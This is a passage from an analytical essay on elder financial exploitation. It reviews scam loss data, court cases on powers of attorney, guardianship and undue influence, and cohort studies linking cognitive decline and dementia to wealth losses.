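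Scams that began on social media accounted for $750 million of reported losses in 2025, about twelve times the 2020 figure. Phone scams took less in total, but their median loss was $3,000, compared with $599 for social media scams. Most of the losses were through bank transfers ($1.03 billion) and cryptocurrency ($603 million). Credit cards were the most common method of payment, but the sums were much smaller.

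The word "stranger" describes some of these people poorly. Novak cites a complaint about a Michigan woman in her seventies who lost $175,000 to someone posing as the actor Johnny Depp. The scammers told her to keep the payments secret from her family. FinCEN would classify this as a scam because the man was an impostor. But the woman may have felt that she was in a relationship with him, and she may have trusted him more than many people trust a cousin or a neighbour. If researchers sorted cases by how much the victim trusted the taker, romance scams would move into the category for trusted people and raise its share.

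### Financial advisers

Advisers have a licence, an employer and a public disciplinary record, so researchers can study them more systematically than relatives or scammers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. It counts an adviser as having committed misconduct if their record includes, for example, a customer dispute that ended in a payment, a final regulatory penalty, or a dismissal after allegations of wrongdoing.

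About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Roughly a third of these advisers had offended more than once, and an adviser with a past offence was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one. The median settlement paid to customers was $40,000.

About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records. Anyone could look up these records for free, so customers had access to the information they needed to avoid these advisers.

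Egan, Matvos and Seru found more adviser misconduct in counties with older, richer and less educated populations, and at firms that served ordinary retail customers. They argued that some firms specialise in customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's history, while others use their reputation to compete for better-informed customers. This fits the idea that cognitively weaker owners attract worse counterparties, but the evidence is indirect. The study did not show that the victims were the older residents of these counties rather than the younger ones, and education is not the same as cognitive ability.

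The 7% figure leaves out misconduct that no customer noticed and includes disputes that a firm may have settled to avoid the cost of fighting them. Most advisers had a clean record after years of handling other people's money, even though they usually knew far more than their customers. Regulation and the threat of dismissal may partly explain this, but the study did not test what would happen without them.

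### The annual loss rate

Dividing older owners' losses by their wealth gives the share they lose as a group. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts put total American household wealth at roughly $165 trillion in 2025. Their older age bands are 55 to 69 and 70 and over, so none starts at 60. By Novak's wealth shares, people aged about 62 or over hold 62% of the total, or $102 trillion. The losses are uncertain enough that $100 trillion is close enough for this calculation.

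| Estimate of yearly losses | Amount | Annual loss rate | Share lost over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FTC, 2025 | $3.0 billion | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| FTC low estimate, 2025 | $13.3 billion | 0.013% | 0.27% |
| AARP estimate, 2023 | $28.3 billion | 0.028% | 0.56% |
| FTC high estimate, 2025 | $119.5 billion | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| FTC high estimate plus AARP's figure for people the victim knows | $139.9 billion | 0.14% | 2.8% |

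Even the last row, which adds theft by people the victim knows to the highest figure for losses to strangers, comes to one dollar in every 700 of older people's wealth each year. An investment fund that charges 1% a year would cost its owners about seven times as much. Halving the estimate of older people's wealth would double every rate in the table, but the highest would still be under 0.3%. On this measure, older Americans as a group keep nearly all of their wealth each year.

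Older people also seem to lose less to fraud than younger people in proportion to what they own. In 2024 people aged 60 and over held around 62% of the wealth but accounted for 42% of reported fraud losses where the victim's age was given. Younger people therefore reported losing about 2.3 times as much per dollar owned. One reason may be that older people keep much of their wealth in houses and pensions, which are hard for a scammer to take quickly. The comparison also leaves out theft by relatives and carers, which may happen much more often to older people.

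Impaired owners could be suffering severe losses even though the average loss is low. Suppose that people with dementia own 5% of older people's wealth, or $5 trillion, and suffer half of the losses. With AARP's total, they would lose 0.28% of their wealth a year, ten times the average. With the highest total, they would lose 1.4% a year, or about 13% over ten years. These shares are only illustrations, but no published total separates impaired owners from the rest, so the low average does not rule out losses this large.

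The richest tenth of American households hold about two-thirds of all household wealth, and many of them pay professionals to manage it. If wealth is distributed similarly among older people and the losses fall entirely on the other nine-tenths, that group's loss rates would be about three times those in the table. A retired teacher or widow whose savings disappear loses close to 100%, and at 80 has little time to earn the money back.

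The numerator also leaves out most bad bargains that break no law. An owner who pays too much for a roof, keeps money in a poor investment or sells a house for too little may not appear in these estimates. These omissions matter for the retiree argument because a more capable counterparty would often have no need to commit fraud. In Mrs Gurney's case, Doherty paid £121,500 less than the court's valuation, and until her daughter sued, the official record showed only an ordinary sale.

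## Court cases and legal records: how assets leave owners who hold title

Mrs Gurney's title allowed her to sell her house, give it away, or authorise somebody else to sell it for her. For someone who wants an older person's property, getting the owner's signature, or the authority to sign in the owner's place, is therefore easier than challenging the owner's title.

In New York, a woman signed a power of attorney giving a man named Ippolito unlimited power to sign her name, and he used it to sign cheques. Prosecutors won 40 convictions against him for possessing forged instruments. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Signing Checks Pursuant to a Power of Attorney Cannot Amount to Forgery* (2013), the state's highest court agreed that those convictions could not stand, even though he signed only her name, without indicating that he was her agent. The ruling covered only forgery, so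 an agent who spends the owner's money on himself can still be guilty of theft. But a prosecutor has to prove what the payments were for, which the cheques may not show.

The main routes differ in what the owner signs and in how long the loss stays hidden.

| Route | Who holds title | Who has effective control | What the owner signs | When the loss becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | The owner | The agent, alone once the owner can no longer act | The power, sometimes years before the loss | When somebody asks for accounts, often after a death |
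| Joint account opened for convenience | Both account holders, at least on paper | Either holder | A bank form adding the second name | When money is missing, or when the survivor claims the balance |
| House in return for care | The carer, once the deed takes effect | The carer, subject to any right the owner keeps to live there | The deed | When the care stops or the carer sells |
| Gifts, loans and changed wills or beneficiaries | The owner, until the gift or death | The owner formally, but often the person the owner relies on | A cheque, loan agreement, will or beneficiary form | When money runs short or a loan goes unpaid; for wills, usually after death |
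| Guardianship | The owner | The guardian, under a court's supervision | Nothing | When a court or relative examines the accounts |
| A carer's or adviser's access | The owner | The owner and the person with access | Sometimes a cheque or account form, sometimes nothing | When somebody reads the statements |
| Authorised transfer to a scammer | The owner, until the payment | The owner, acting on the scammer's story | The payment | Hours to months later, when the promised benefit fails to appear |

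### Powers of attorney and joint accounts

In June 1999 George Ferrara, a retired stockbroker in Florida with no wife or children, made a will that left everything to the Salvation Army. He went into hospital that December, and his nephew Dominick came to help. In January Dominick flew with him to New York, where Ferrara entered an assisted living facility, malnourished and seriously ill. Ten days later Ferrara signed a standard New York power of attorney. The printed form let his agents give certain close relatives up to $10,000 each a year. He also initialled a typed addition that allowed unlimited gifts to his brother or to Dominick, who were the agents. He died 18 days after signing, and by then Dominick had transferred about $820,000 to himself.

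Judge Read (2006) wrote in *Matter of Ferrara* that the lawyer who notarised the form was acting only as a notary and gave Ferrara no advice. Ferrara read the form in front of her and Dominick explained it, but she could not recall anyone mentioning the word "gift". The Salvation Army found out about the will only because a doctor in Florida had asked Ferrara's lawyer there about an unpaid bill.

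Two courts sided with Dominick. The first found that Ferrara had been competent and had signed correctly. It also ruled that the charity had to prove the gifts invalid, because the document expressly allowed gifts to the agent. New York's highest court reversed the decision in June 2006, more than six years after the transfers. It held that agents must make gifts in the owner's best interest, which meant carrying out the owner's financial, estate or tax plans. Giving Dominick nearly everything, against the terms of a recent will, did not carry out any such plan. Nobody had alleged forgery, and the courts disagreed only about what the document Ferrara signed allowed Dominick to do.

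In 2025, a New York court restated in *Matter of Rosenthal* the general rule that agents may not give themselves the owner's property unless the document specifically authorises gifts. An agent who wants the money therefore has a reason to get a clause like Ferrara's added. An owner who trusts the agent enough to sign the form will probably also initial the clause. The best-interest rule then protects the owner only if somebody later goes to court.

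Joint accounts can cause similar trouble with less paperwork. An older person who adds a daughter's name to an account usually wants help with the bills, but the bank will normally let either holder withdraw the whole balance. In many such accounts, the survivor also takes whatever is left when the other holder dies. Suppose a widow with three children shares an $80,000 account with one daughter. If the daughter spends $30,000 of it on herself, the statement shows a withdrawal by an account holder. If she takes nothing, she may still receive the full $80,000 when her mother dies, even though the will divides everything equally. Her brother and sister would have to show, without their mother's testimony, that she had only wanted help with the bills.

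### Houses, gifts and wills

An owner who needs help but has little cash can offer the house in return for care. The deed transfers the house at once, but the care is due over the following years. If the care stops, the former owner may have to sue the person they relied on for it. A right to live in the house for life reduces the risk of homelessness, but the former owner still cannot sell the house to pay someone else for care.

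Owners can transfer property out of gratitude, without a definite bargain. LexPlug's *O'NEILL v. Dennis* describes a 1952 California case about a woman in her eighties, with poor health and hearing, who lived alone on property she had owned since 1906. Mr Dennis, an employee of her sister, did small favours for her and managed her tax payments. She told him and others that she wanted him to have the property. He hired someone to prepare the deed and found the notary. Under the rule in the case, a trusted person who benefits from a deal must prove that it was fair and that the other side acted voluntarily, with full knowledge. Her stated wish to make the gift did not settle the matter, because Dennis had arranged the transfer.

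Some transfers for care are probably fair. Frank Maika had signed a power of attorney that did not allow gifts. His agents were several of his children, and a majority of them voted to transfer his house to two of the children as payment for more than seven years of care. He kept the right to live there. In *Matter of Maika* (2023), four judges of the New York Court of Appeals upheld the transfer as compensation, citing unrebutted evidence that the two had repeatedly asked for payment. Two judges dissented because nobody had shown that Maika wanted the transfer or that it was in his best interest. They also thought that one of the agents, Philip Maika, might have acted for his own benefit. Seven years of paid care could easily cost as much as a house, so we cannot tell from the deed alone whether the children exploited their father or gave him a good bargain.

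Changing a will takes nothing from the owner during life. The loss falls on the people or charities the owner would otherwise have chosen.

The best-known example is Brooke Astor, a New York philanthropist whose fortune Courthouse News puts at $185 million. She was diagnosed with moderate dementia in 2001. Her son, Anthony Marshall, already stood to inherit her real estate and to receive 5% of the value of a large trust each year, with the remaining principal going to charities of his choice. In 2003 he began pressing her long-time lawyer to help him get more. He and another lawyer, Francis Morrissey, arranged the first lawyer's dismissal, and Marshall used his power of attorney to appoint a replacement his mother had never met.

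In 2004 Mrs Astor herself signed an amendment to her will after a 20-minute meeting with the new lawyer. It gave Marshall the property in the trust outright and removed the requirement that any of it go to charity. A later amendment cut the money intended for charity by about another $5.75 million, and the jury found that Morrissey had forged her signature on it.

Marshall also took money while she was alive. In 2005 he used the power of attorney to give himself a backdated pay rise of more than $2 million for managing her finances, and he spent some of it on a 55-foot yacht. On appeal, he argued that the law at the time let him make unlimited gifts to himself, whether or not they were in her interest. The judges did not have to decide this, because the charge concerned his pay. They reversed one conviction, over his use of her secretary for his theatre company, partly because Mrs Astor had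 supported his theatre ventures. Even in this case, some of the exploitation was hard to distinguish from a mother's help for her son.

Marshall's son made the first allegations in 2006, and Mrs Astor died the following year at 105. A jury convicted Marshall on 14 of 16 counts after a 19-week trial, according to Reuters' *Son guilty of stealing from NY socialite Astor*. The Observer-Reporter's *NYC heir, 89, sent to prison in Astor theft case* reports that he began his sentence of one to three years almost seven years after the dispute became public. The estate spent five years in the probate courts before a settlement sent millions to charity, according to Tanya Roth of the legal publisher FindLaw. The prosecution's witnesses included Henry Kissinger and David Rockefeller, and few older people have friends whose testimony would attract as much attention.

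### Guardians

An owner can lose control of their property without signing anything. When a court finds an adult incompetent, it can appoint a guardian to make decisions for that person, called the ward. *Guardianships* (2010), an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that wards typically lose the right to sign contracts and to buy or sell real estate. They still own their property, but the guardian manages it under the supervision of a state or local court.

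April Parks ran a Nevada company called A Private Professional Guardian. According to Associated Press' *Ex-Appointed Guardian Admits Exploiting Wards Of The Court* (2018), she, her husband, her office manager and a lawyer took plea deals over thefts from and overbilling of hundreds of victims, which prosecutors put at more than $550,000. The company charged wards extra for home visits to deliver holiday gifts. Rudy North, one of the wards, told the Boulder City Review that Parks moved him and his wife from their home to an assisted living facility and soon sold nearly all their possessions. A judge sentenced Parks to 16 to 40 years in prison and ordered her to pay victims almost $560,000, the Las Vegas Sun reports.

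North said the guardianship had cost him more than $1 million in assets, according to a second Associated Press report (2018). That is nearly double what prosecutors said all the victims had lost combined. If "hundreds" of victims means at least 200, the prosecutors' total averages less than $3,000 per victim. North's figure and the prosecutors' total could both be right, because criminal charges cover only what prosecutors can prove was taken unlawfully. North may also have been counting belongings that sold for too little, or fees that nobody could prove were improper.

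The GAO examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people, or about $34,000 each. Courts had failed to screen the guardian adequately in six cases and had failed to supervise the guardian in twelve. In Missouri, a taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery got to know a retired antiques dealer by driving him to restaurants and the bank, then became his guardian and embezzled more than $640,000. In Colorado, a guardian filed no interim financial reports for three years, and court examiners told the ward's family that they lacked the time and knowledge to deal with the case.

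The estate of one New York ward, a retired judge, fell from several million dollars to almost nothing in six years. Court records showed that his guardian, a lawyer, had misappropriated at least $327,000 and had spent $120,000 of his money renovating a property he no longer owned. Taxes, interest and penalties came to another $1 million. Misappropriation seems to explain only a small part of the loss, so neglect and bad management may have cost him more than theft.

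GAO investigators also tested guardian certification in four states. They used two fictitious identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and in every state they either obtained certification or met the requirements for it. They had deliberately chosen states that did not require fingerprint checks or lengthy training, so stricter programmes might have caught them.

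The audit cannot show how common such abuse is. The GAO selected cases that had ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, and it looked for ones with large losses or professional guardians. It found hundreds of allegations in 45 states and the District of Columbia, but it could not calculate a rate because it found no organisation that counted guardianships nationally. The extent of the problem was still unknown in a later GAO report, according to Emily Gurnon's *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard*.

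### Carers, advisers and scammers

Relatives and carers often have easy access to an older person's money. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* describes people who held the older person's card, chequebook or online password, or could easily get it. They withdrew cash, paid their own bills and made little effort to hide it. Some took the older person to the bank counter to make the withdrawal. Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of the theft cases, followed by professional carers. The average reported theft was $98,863 and the average reported scam was $129,483. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's earlier study found the opposite order, so it is uncertain whether people the victim knows take more per case than strangers do.

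Professionals may have access to clients' money for years, and clients expect them to move it. FA Magazine reports that one attorney took nearly half a million dollars from two elderly women over several years. A client who relies on a lawyer to check for irregularities is unlikely to notice when that lawyer takes the money.

Someone who pays a scammer keeps title and formal control until the money leaves the account. Bank staff described customers who seemed nervous, could not give a consistent reason for the payment, and sometimes stayed on the phone throughout the visit with a person who appeared to be directing them. These customers were the real account holders, and they were asking the bank to make the payment. If a family member used the same customer's card, the bank would see a similar record, with valid details and a transaction the account allowed.

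In an account takeover, criminals use stolen or guessed login details to make payments the owner never approved. Most of the scam reports FinCEN analysed mentioned it. The thieves deceive the bank instead of persuading the owner, which makes the crime closer to ordinary burglary. Owners who lose assets they hold title to have usually consented to the transfer, but account takeover shows that they can also lose them without consenting.

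### Which losses reach a court

Chance plays a large part in exposing exploitation. In Ferrara's case, the doctor's unpaid bill exposed it. In one of the GAO's cases, in Kansas, a couple abused and exploited the residents of a group home for nearly two decades. The authorities began investigating after children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. The judge said that without those children, the home would still have been in business.

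The people who sue also tend to have lost a lot. The Salvation Army had lost a legacy worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a widow who leaves $15,000 and has no close family may have nobody who would pay a lawyer to find out where the rest went. Disappointed heirs also sometimes sue over gifts that were genuine. The cases can show that each route works, but not which routes are more common, and the amounts involved are a poor guide to the typical loss.

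### How undue influence works in practice

Most documents in these cases carry a genuine signature, so a challenger has to contest how the taker obtained it. A court can rely on direct evidence of threats or pressure, but usually there is none, and the challenger needs the presumption of undue influence.

English courts presume undue influence when one party trusts the other and their relationship does not readily explain the transaction, as Mr Pritler's case showed. One party's ascendancy over the other can take the place of trust, according to Estates Gazette's summary of a dispute over a bungalow. The trusted party must then justify the transaction because, as the judge in *De Wind v Wedge* (The National Archives) explained, someone who has placed that much trust in another person is vulnerable to exploitation. In Mr Pritler's case, Sir Martin Nourse quoted an older ruling that courts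 intervene on grounds of public policy, to prevent abuse of the relationship, and not because the recipient has done wrong.

American states use different tests for undue influence. A 2019 judgment, excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, lists the three conditions of California's traditional rule for wills. The beneficiary must have had a confidential relationship with the person making the will, must have taken an active part in getting it prepared or signed, and must benefit unduly. The Florida Bar describes a 1950 case with similar facts. The main beneficiary had the trust of a man whose drinking had impaired his mind, helped to draft his will and kept it afterwards. The court declared the will void because the beneficiary could not disprove undue influence. A beneficiary who stays away from the lawyer's office makes the second condition much harder to prove.

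California closes part of that gap with a separate rule for carers. Its probate code, as published by Public.Law, presumes that a dependent adult's gift to a carer resulted from fraud or undue influence if the document making the gift was signed during the period of care or within 90 days before or after it. The carer can keep the gift only by proving otherwise with clear and convincing evidence.

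The Maine Legislature's *Undue influence* covers a wider set of people. It presumes undue influence when an elderly person who depends on others transfers real estate, or makes a major transfer of money or goods, for less than full value. The recipient can be a relative, friend, neighbour, carer, adviser, member of the clergy or housemate. The presumption does not apply if an independent lawyer represented the older person. Doherty would probably have counted as a friend or as someone who provided services, and a firm that also acted for him could hardly have represented Mrs Gurney independently. But she might not have counted as dependent on others, and a statute that requires dependence can miss people whose main weakness is poor judgement.

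Even when the presumption of undue influence applies, in some courts it disappears once the recipient produces enough evidence against it, and the challenger then has to prove the influence. *A Donor's Rights to Disposition of Assets Versus Undue Influence Protection* notes that American lawyers sometimes call this a "bursting bubble". In *Hicks v. Hicks ex rel. Wilson* (Glickstein, 1986), a Florida appeal court let a granddaughter keep property because she had given a reasonable explanation for the transfer. Unusually, the original owner had brought the case. Norris McLaughlin's *Undue Influence Can Unwind Lifetime Gifts* says that parents rarely challenge gifts to their children, and describes a New Jersey mother, Mrs Andrade, who did so and lost.

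Making such challenges easier could harm older owners. They are entitled to reward the people who look after them, and the "bursting bubble" article warns that weak lawsuits could discourage people from volunteering to help. If a presumption were nearly impossible to rebut, nobody could safely accept a house even from a competent owner. But when courts defer more to an owner's stated wishes, a taker gains more by influencing those wishes before the owner sees a lawyer.

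An Idaho case shows how hard it is to judge undue influence. A widow amended a family trust to make her daughter, who lived with her and cared for her, the sole beneficiary, cutting out her late husband's children. Her lawyer had raised the possibility of undue influence. According to The ALI Adviser, the state's supreme court upheld the change in 2022, partly because witnesses described her as "convincingly insistent" that her daughter did not tell her what to do. She may well have been right, but someone under a carer's influence might insist just as strongly, especially if she believed the idea was her own.

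The doctrine also gives limited help to someone who has made a bad deal. California's civil definition, reproduced by LegalFix's *Section 15610.70* (2019), requires "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the other side's apparent authority, tactics such as haste and secrecy, and whether the result was fair. But FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* includes a provision that an unfair result is not enough on its own. The rule may therefore not apply to a more capable buyer who stays polite, gives the owner plenty of time and still gets the house for half its value.

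### Why capacity tests miss persuasion

A court deciding whether someone had the capacity to make a will traditionally asks whether they understood that they were making one, roughly what they owned, and who might expect to inherit. This test does not show whether the person could refuse the beneficiary's requests or tell when the beneficiary was lying.

WBASNY's *Ageism Elder Abuse and Financial Exploitation During COVID and Beyond* (2024), training material from the state's women's bar association, includes a New York dispute over a will signed in 2018. The trial court found that the woman had the capacity to make the will but rejected it as the product of undue influence. The beneficiary appealed. A doctor who tested her understanding on the day she signed could have correctly found that she had capacity and still not prevented the loss.

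English law requires a little more. To have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. The requirement to weigh information comes closer to testing judgement, but a person can weigh only the information they have. Mr Pritler did not know about the tax on his gift, and Ferrara heard the terms of his power of attorney from the nephew who stood to gain from it. Even without being confused, either man could make a decision he might have rejected with better information. Under the Act, an unwise decision such as a bad bargain is also not enough by itself to prove incapacity.

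The taker often has some choice over the timing, too. Capacity can vary from week to week, and a beneficiary who lives with the owner can arrange an appointment with a lawyer for a good day. Someone with mild dementia may follow a short explanation well enough to repeat it to the lawyer, but forget that they gave a different instruction a month earlier. A lawyer would have had little time to discover such a problem in Mrs Astor's 20-minute meeting, particularly a lawyer who had never known her when she was well.

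Courts could raise the standard and require owners to show that they can resist pressure and spot a misleading proposal. Many people who manage their affairs well would probably fail, and some would end up with guardians. They would lose the right to make their own bargains, including bad ones, and be exposed to guardians like April Parks. Independent advice is less drastic because the owner keeps the final decision. A lawyer might have saved Ferrara's money by asking him, in private, why his nephew needed the power to make unlimited gifts to himself. But the Idaho widow's lawyer raised a similar concern, and she told him not to worry.

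## Cohort studies and controlled tests: how far weaker cognition explains the losses

Court records mostly describe an owner's mind in hindsight, after someone has challenged a transaction. Cohort studies can show whether cognition weakened before the owner lost money. But researchers cannot assign people to cognitive decline, and something else that changes in the same years, such as widowhood or illness, may have caused the loss. Experiments on susceptibility present every participant with the same approach, so differences in the response cannot come from thieves choosing some targets over others.

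### Missed payments before a diagnosis

Credit records are better evidence than a survey because they do not depend on an impaired person's memory. *The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, 2020) linked 20 years of credit records to the Medicare claims of more than 80,000 older Americans living alone. People who later received a dementia diagnosis were missing more payments up to six years before it. They were also more likely to have a subprime credit score, which marks a borrower as risky.

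A much larger study has since confirmed the pattern. Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, matched credit and Medicare records by Social Security number for nearly half a million people diagnosed with a memory disorder and about two million who were not. They compared each person with their own earlier record, so a lifelong habit of paying late could not explain the result. Missed payments became more common seven years before diagnosis, and credit scores began to fall six months later.

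| Time of measurement | Increase in the chance of a missed payment (percentage points) | Approximate resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, about six years before diagnosis | | 7.6% |
| Five years before | 0.49 | 8.1% |
| Three years before | 0.69 | 8.3% |
| Two years before | 1.0 | 8.6% |
| One year before | 1.5 | 9.1% |
| Last months before | 2.2 | 9.8% |
| Six months after | 3.1 | 10.7% |

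For people living alone, these effects were two to three times as large as in the earlier study, which had matched its records less precisely, but they were still small in absolute terms. Just before diagnosis, about nine in ten people were keeping up with all their payments. Average credit scores had dropped by about seven points, compared with the 40 points that separate a prime score from a subprime one.

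Gresenz and colleagues repeated the analysis for other conditions to check whether illness in general was responsible. They found no such pattern in the years before a diagnosis of cancer, a broken hip or arthritis. Glaucoma and high cholesterol showed a similar but much weaker pattern.

That makes early dementia the likely cause, but Gresenz and colleagues point out that besides weakening reasoning, dementia can make people apathetic, irritable, less inhibited and less conscientious. Any of these changes could lead to an unpaid bill, and credit records don't show whether one of them or poor memory was the cause. Dementia is therefore limited evidence about a healthy owner who is merely outmatched, because that owner would have none of these symptoms.

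### Wealth before and after dementia

Dementia is expensive, so wealth can fall after it begins without any bad decision or theft. *Financial Implications of Dementia* (Choi, Langa and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,387 Americans who developed dementia and 2,387 similar people who did not. Over eight years, median wealth in the dementia group fell from $79,339 to $30,490, and out-of-pocket medical spending per two-year period rose from about $4,000 to $10,000. The other group's finances did not change significantly. An extra $6,000 in each of four two-year periods would come to $24,000, or about half of the dementia group's fall in wealth.

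Care costs are a poorer explanation for losses that begin years earlier. In *Dementia and Long-Run Trajectories in Household Finances*, Li, McGarry and colleagues (2026) compared 2,312 people in the Health and Retirement Study who developed dementia with 8,431 who did not. They counted someone as having dementia once the probability estimated from the survey's cognitive tests reached 50%, so the results do not depend on when someone saw a doctor. They weighted the comparison group to match the dementia group on age, sex, education, race and marital status.

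Between eight and six years before dementia began, the dementia group had about $30,000 less wealth on average than the comparison group, and the gap held steady. By onset it had grown to $124,000. The dementia group's average wealth had fallen by 29%, from $525,000 to $373,000, while the comparison group's had fallen by roughly 10%. On these figures, the dementia group's extra loss was about 18% of its starting wealth. The extra loss was $51,000, or about 10%, under a second method that used only changes within each person over time.

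Li and colleagues then tested other explanations. Annual earnings fell by less than $1,000 relative to the comparison group, and only at onset. About half of the dementia group had already stopped earning six years before onset. This partly revises the team's previous account. *Dementia and Long-Run Changes in Financial Health Among US Households* (Li, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) had given leaving work early and poor investments as the two main causes.

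Medical costs rose by between $1,000 and $1,600 a year before onset and by about $4,000 a year around it. That adds up to at most $14,000 over six years, just over a quarter of the $51,000. Households showed no sign of spending more overall, though the spending data came from a smaller sample and were imprecise.

Families also did not seem to be giving money away so that Medicaid, the public programme for people with few assets, would pay for a nursing home. The dementia group was slightly less likely than the comparison group to give money to children. Two years before onset, people in the dementia group put their chance of entering a nursing home within five years at 18.9%, almost the same as the comparison group's 18.4%. By onset, more than 20% of the dementia group were living in one.

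Six years before onset, both groups held about $92,000 in stocks, bonds and investment accounts. By onset, the dementia group had lost about $20,000 of this relative to the other group, while retirement accounts, which restrict withdrawals, showed no relative change. This pattern fits poor management or exploitation but doesn't prove either, because a household that needed cash would also draw on its most accessible savings first.

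About half of the relative loss by onset was in property, mostly because people gave up their homes when they moved into nursing homes. The other half, about $26,000, was in financial assets and is a safer measure of poor decisions. It equals 5% of starting wealth over six years, or around 0.8% a year. The highest estimate of what older Americans as a group lose to exploitation was 0.14% a year. People approaching dementia therefore seem to lose wealth several times faster than that, although the survey cannot show how much was stolen. *The WALLET Study* notes the same limit in earlier research on memory and wealth, which had no data on how people managed their money from day to day.

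Losing money could also damage the mind, perhaps through stress. In *Negative Wealth Shock and Cognitive Decline and Dementia*, people who had suffered a sudden large loss of wealth later developed dementia at 1.27 times the rate of those who had not. But the same association would appear if early, undetected dementia caused such losses.

Li and colleagues tested whether cognition or wealth changed first. Weaker cognition predicted lower wealth over the following six years, but they found no significant effect of wealth on later cognition. They report a p-value of 0.805 for the second result, but the test statistic printed beside it (5.98, with three degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.11. Neither p-value is significant at the 5% level, though 0.11 gives weaker grounds for ruling out an effect.

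Mazzonna and Peracchi (2024) provide better evidence in *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?* They calculated how much each household's wealth should have changed from the assets it already held and market movements. These gains and losses were outside the household's control, and they did not affect the chance of severe memory loss. Stress from losing money is therefore unlikely to explain much of the link, at least for ordinary market losses.

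### People who do not notice their decline

In *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy*, Michael Finke, John Howe and Sandra Huston found that scores on a test of financial knowledge fell by about one percentage point a year after age 60, but people's confidence in their financial decisions did not fall. Owners who know their judgement is failing can hand the accounts to a spouse or choose investments that need no attention, while those who do not know may keep trading and do worse than if they had left the money alone.

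Mazzonna and Peracchi tested this idea on 16,270 people aged 50 to 80 who answered the financial questions for their households in the Health and Retirement Study. At each interview, participants heard ten words and tried to recall them immediately and again a few minutes later. The researchers counted a drop of at least 20% in the combined score over two years as a severe memory loss. Before the test, participants said whether their memory was better, worse or about the same as last time. Among those with a severe loss, 77% said it was the same or better.

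These unaware people lost about $31,000 more over the two years than similar people whose memory had not dropped, or around 8% of average wealth. Those who had noticed their decline lost about $5,000 more, which was not statistically different from zero. When the person with memory loss did not manage the household's finances, losses did not differ significantly between aware and unaware people, which suggests that unaware people's own financial decisions caused their larger losses. Unaware people who had recently traded shares lost the most financial wealth, about $58,000, compared with $10,000 to $11,000 for those who had not traded or owned no shares.

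Mazzonna and Peracchi also found no sign that unaware people were spending more, giving more to their children or expecting to die sooner. They think bad investments explain more of the loss than fraud does, but their data do not separate the two. Investment mistakes would not easily explain the losses from savings accounts and from a category that includes jewellery and collections.

However, noticing the decline made little measurable difference for most households, and the evidence that it matters comes largely from the richest. In the wealthiest quarter, unaware people lost $52,000 while aware people gained $41,000, though the estimated gain is so imprecise that the true change could have been a loss. In the next quarter down, unaware people lost $12,900 and aware people lost $9,500. In the poorer half, the difference was under $2,000.

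The memory test is also noisy. About 20% of people without a severe memory loss said that their memory had got worse, hardly fewer than the 23% of people with one. Only about 9% of those with a severe loss had another over the next two years, compared with 28% of everyone else. If the first drop usually marked the start of a steady decline, people who had one should not be so much less likely to have another. Many of them had probably just scored unusually well on the test before the drop, so they were right that their memory had not changed. Random errors tend to hide a real effect, so they do not explain the wealth losses. But they do make 77% probably too high an estimate of how often people miss a real decline.

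Diagnosis provides a separate test, since people and their families learn from it about a problem they may have missed. In the University of Washington's *The costs of dementia begin long before the diagnosis*, Jing Li says that decisions can become impaired without the person or their relatives knowing. In the 2026 study, 29% of the dementia group had reported a diagnosis of a memory condition by the time their test scores indicated dementia. The financial wealth of those with a diagnosis almost caught up with the comparison group's within four years, while the gap kept widening for the rest.

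The two groups had similar education and health. The diagnosed were somewhat more likely to be married, but marriage by itself did not reduce the losses. Still, who received a diagnosis was not random. Those with one may have had more attentive relatives, who would have protected their money anyway. Credit records also show a slower recovery, as missed payments peaked in the six months after diagnosis and remained more than two percentage points above the baseline for the next three years.

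Other studies suggest that people can sense a problem and still lose money. In 2018, 304 people rated their own financial vulnerability on a six-question scale, and Leguizamon and colleagues checked which of them reported a later fraud in 2022. The rate was 1.9% in the lowest-scoring third, 4.8% in the middle third and 12.5% in the highest. Only 19 people reported fraud, so these rates are rough, but many of the victims had recognised that they were vulnerable.

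*Practical judgment in aging* compared 30 people with normal cognition, 30 with mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline that falls short of dementia) and 33 who felt that their thinking had got worse. The last group was rated as easier to exploit than the people with normal cognition. This fits poorly with Mazzonna and Peracchi's finding that people who reported worse memory, but whose test scores had not dropped, lost no extra wealth. Awareness probably helps most when it leads people to hand over control of their money, but those who feel less sharp may carry on as before.

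### Scam awareness and a fake government agency

Researchers at Rush University in Chicago have tested the cognition of older volunteers every year since 1997. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2012) calculated how fast 420 of these volunteers, all without dementia, had declined over an average of 5.5 years. The researchers then measured susceptibility to scams with a short questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether people felt they always had to answer the phone. Faster decline predicted greater susceptibility, even among the 334 people with no cognitive impairment.

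The effect was modest. Declining one standard deviation faster, a typical difference between participants, changed scores by little more than a tenth of a point on the questionnaire's seven-point scale, about as much as being five years older. Cognition was much more closely related to how well the same people compared mutual funds and health plans. Spotting a scam seems to depend less on general mental ability than choosing a fund does, though a five-item questionnaire may also be a weak measure of how well people spot scams.

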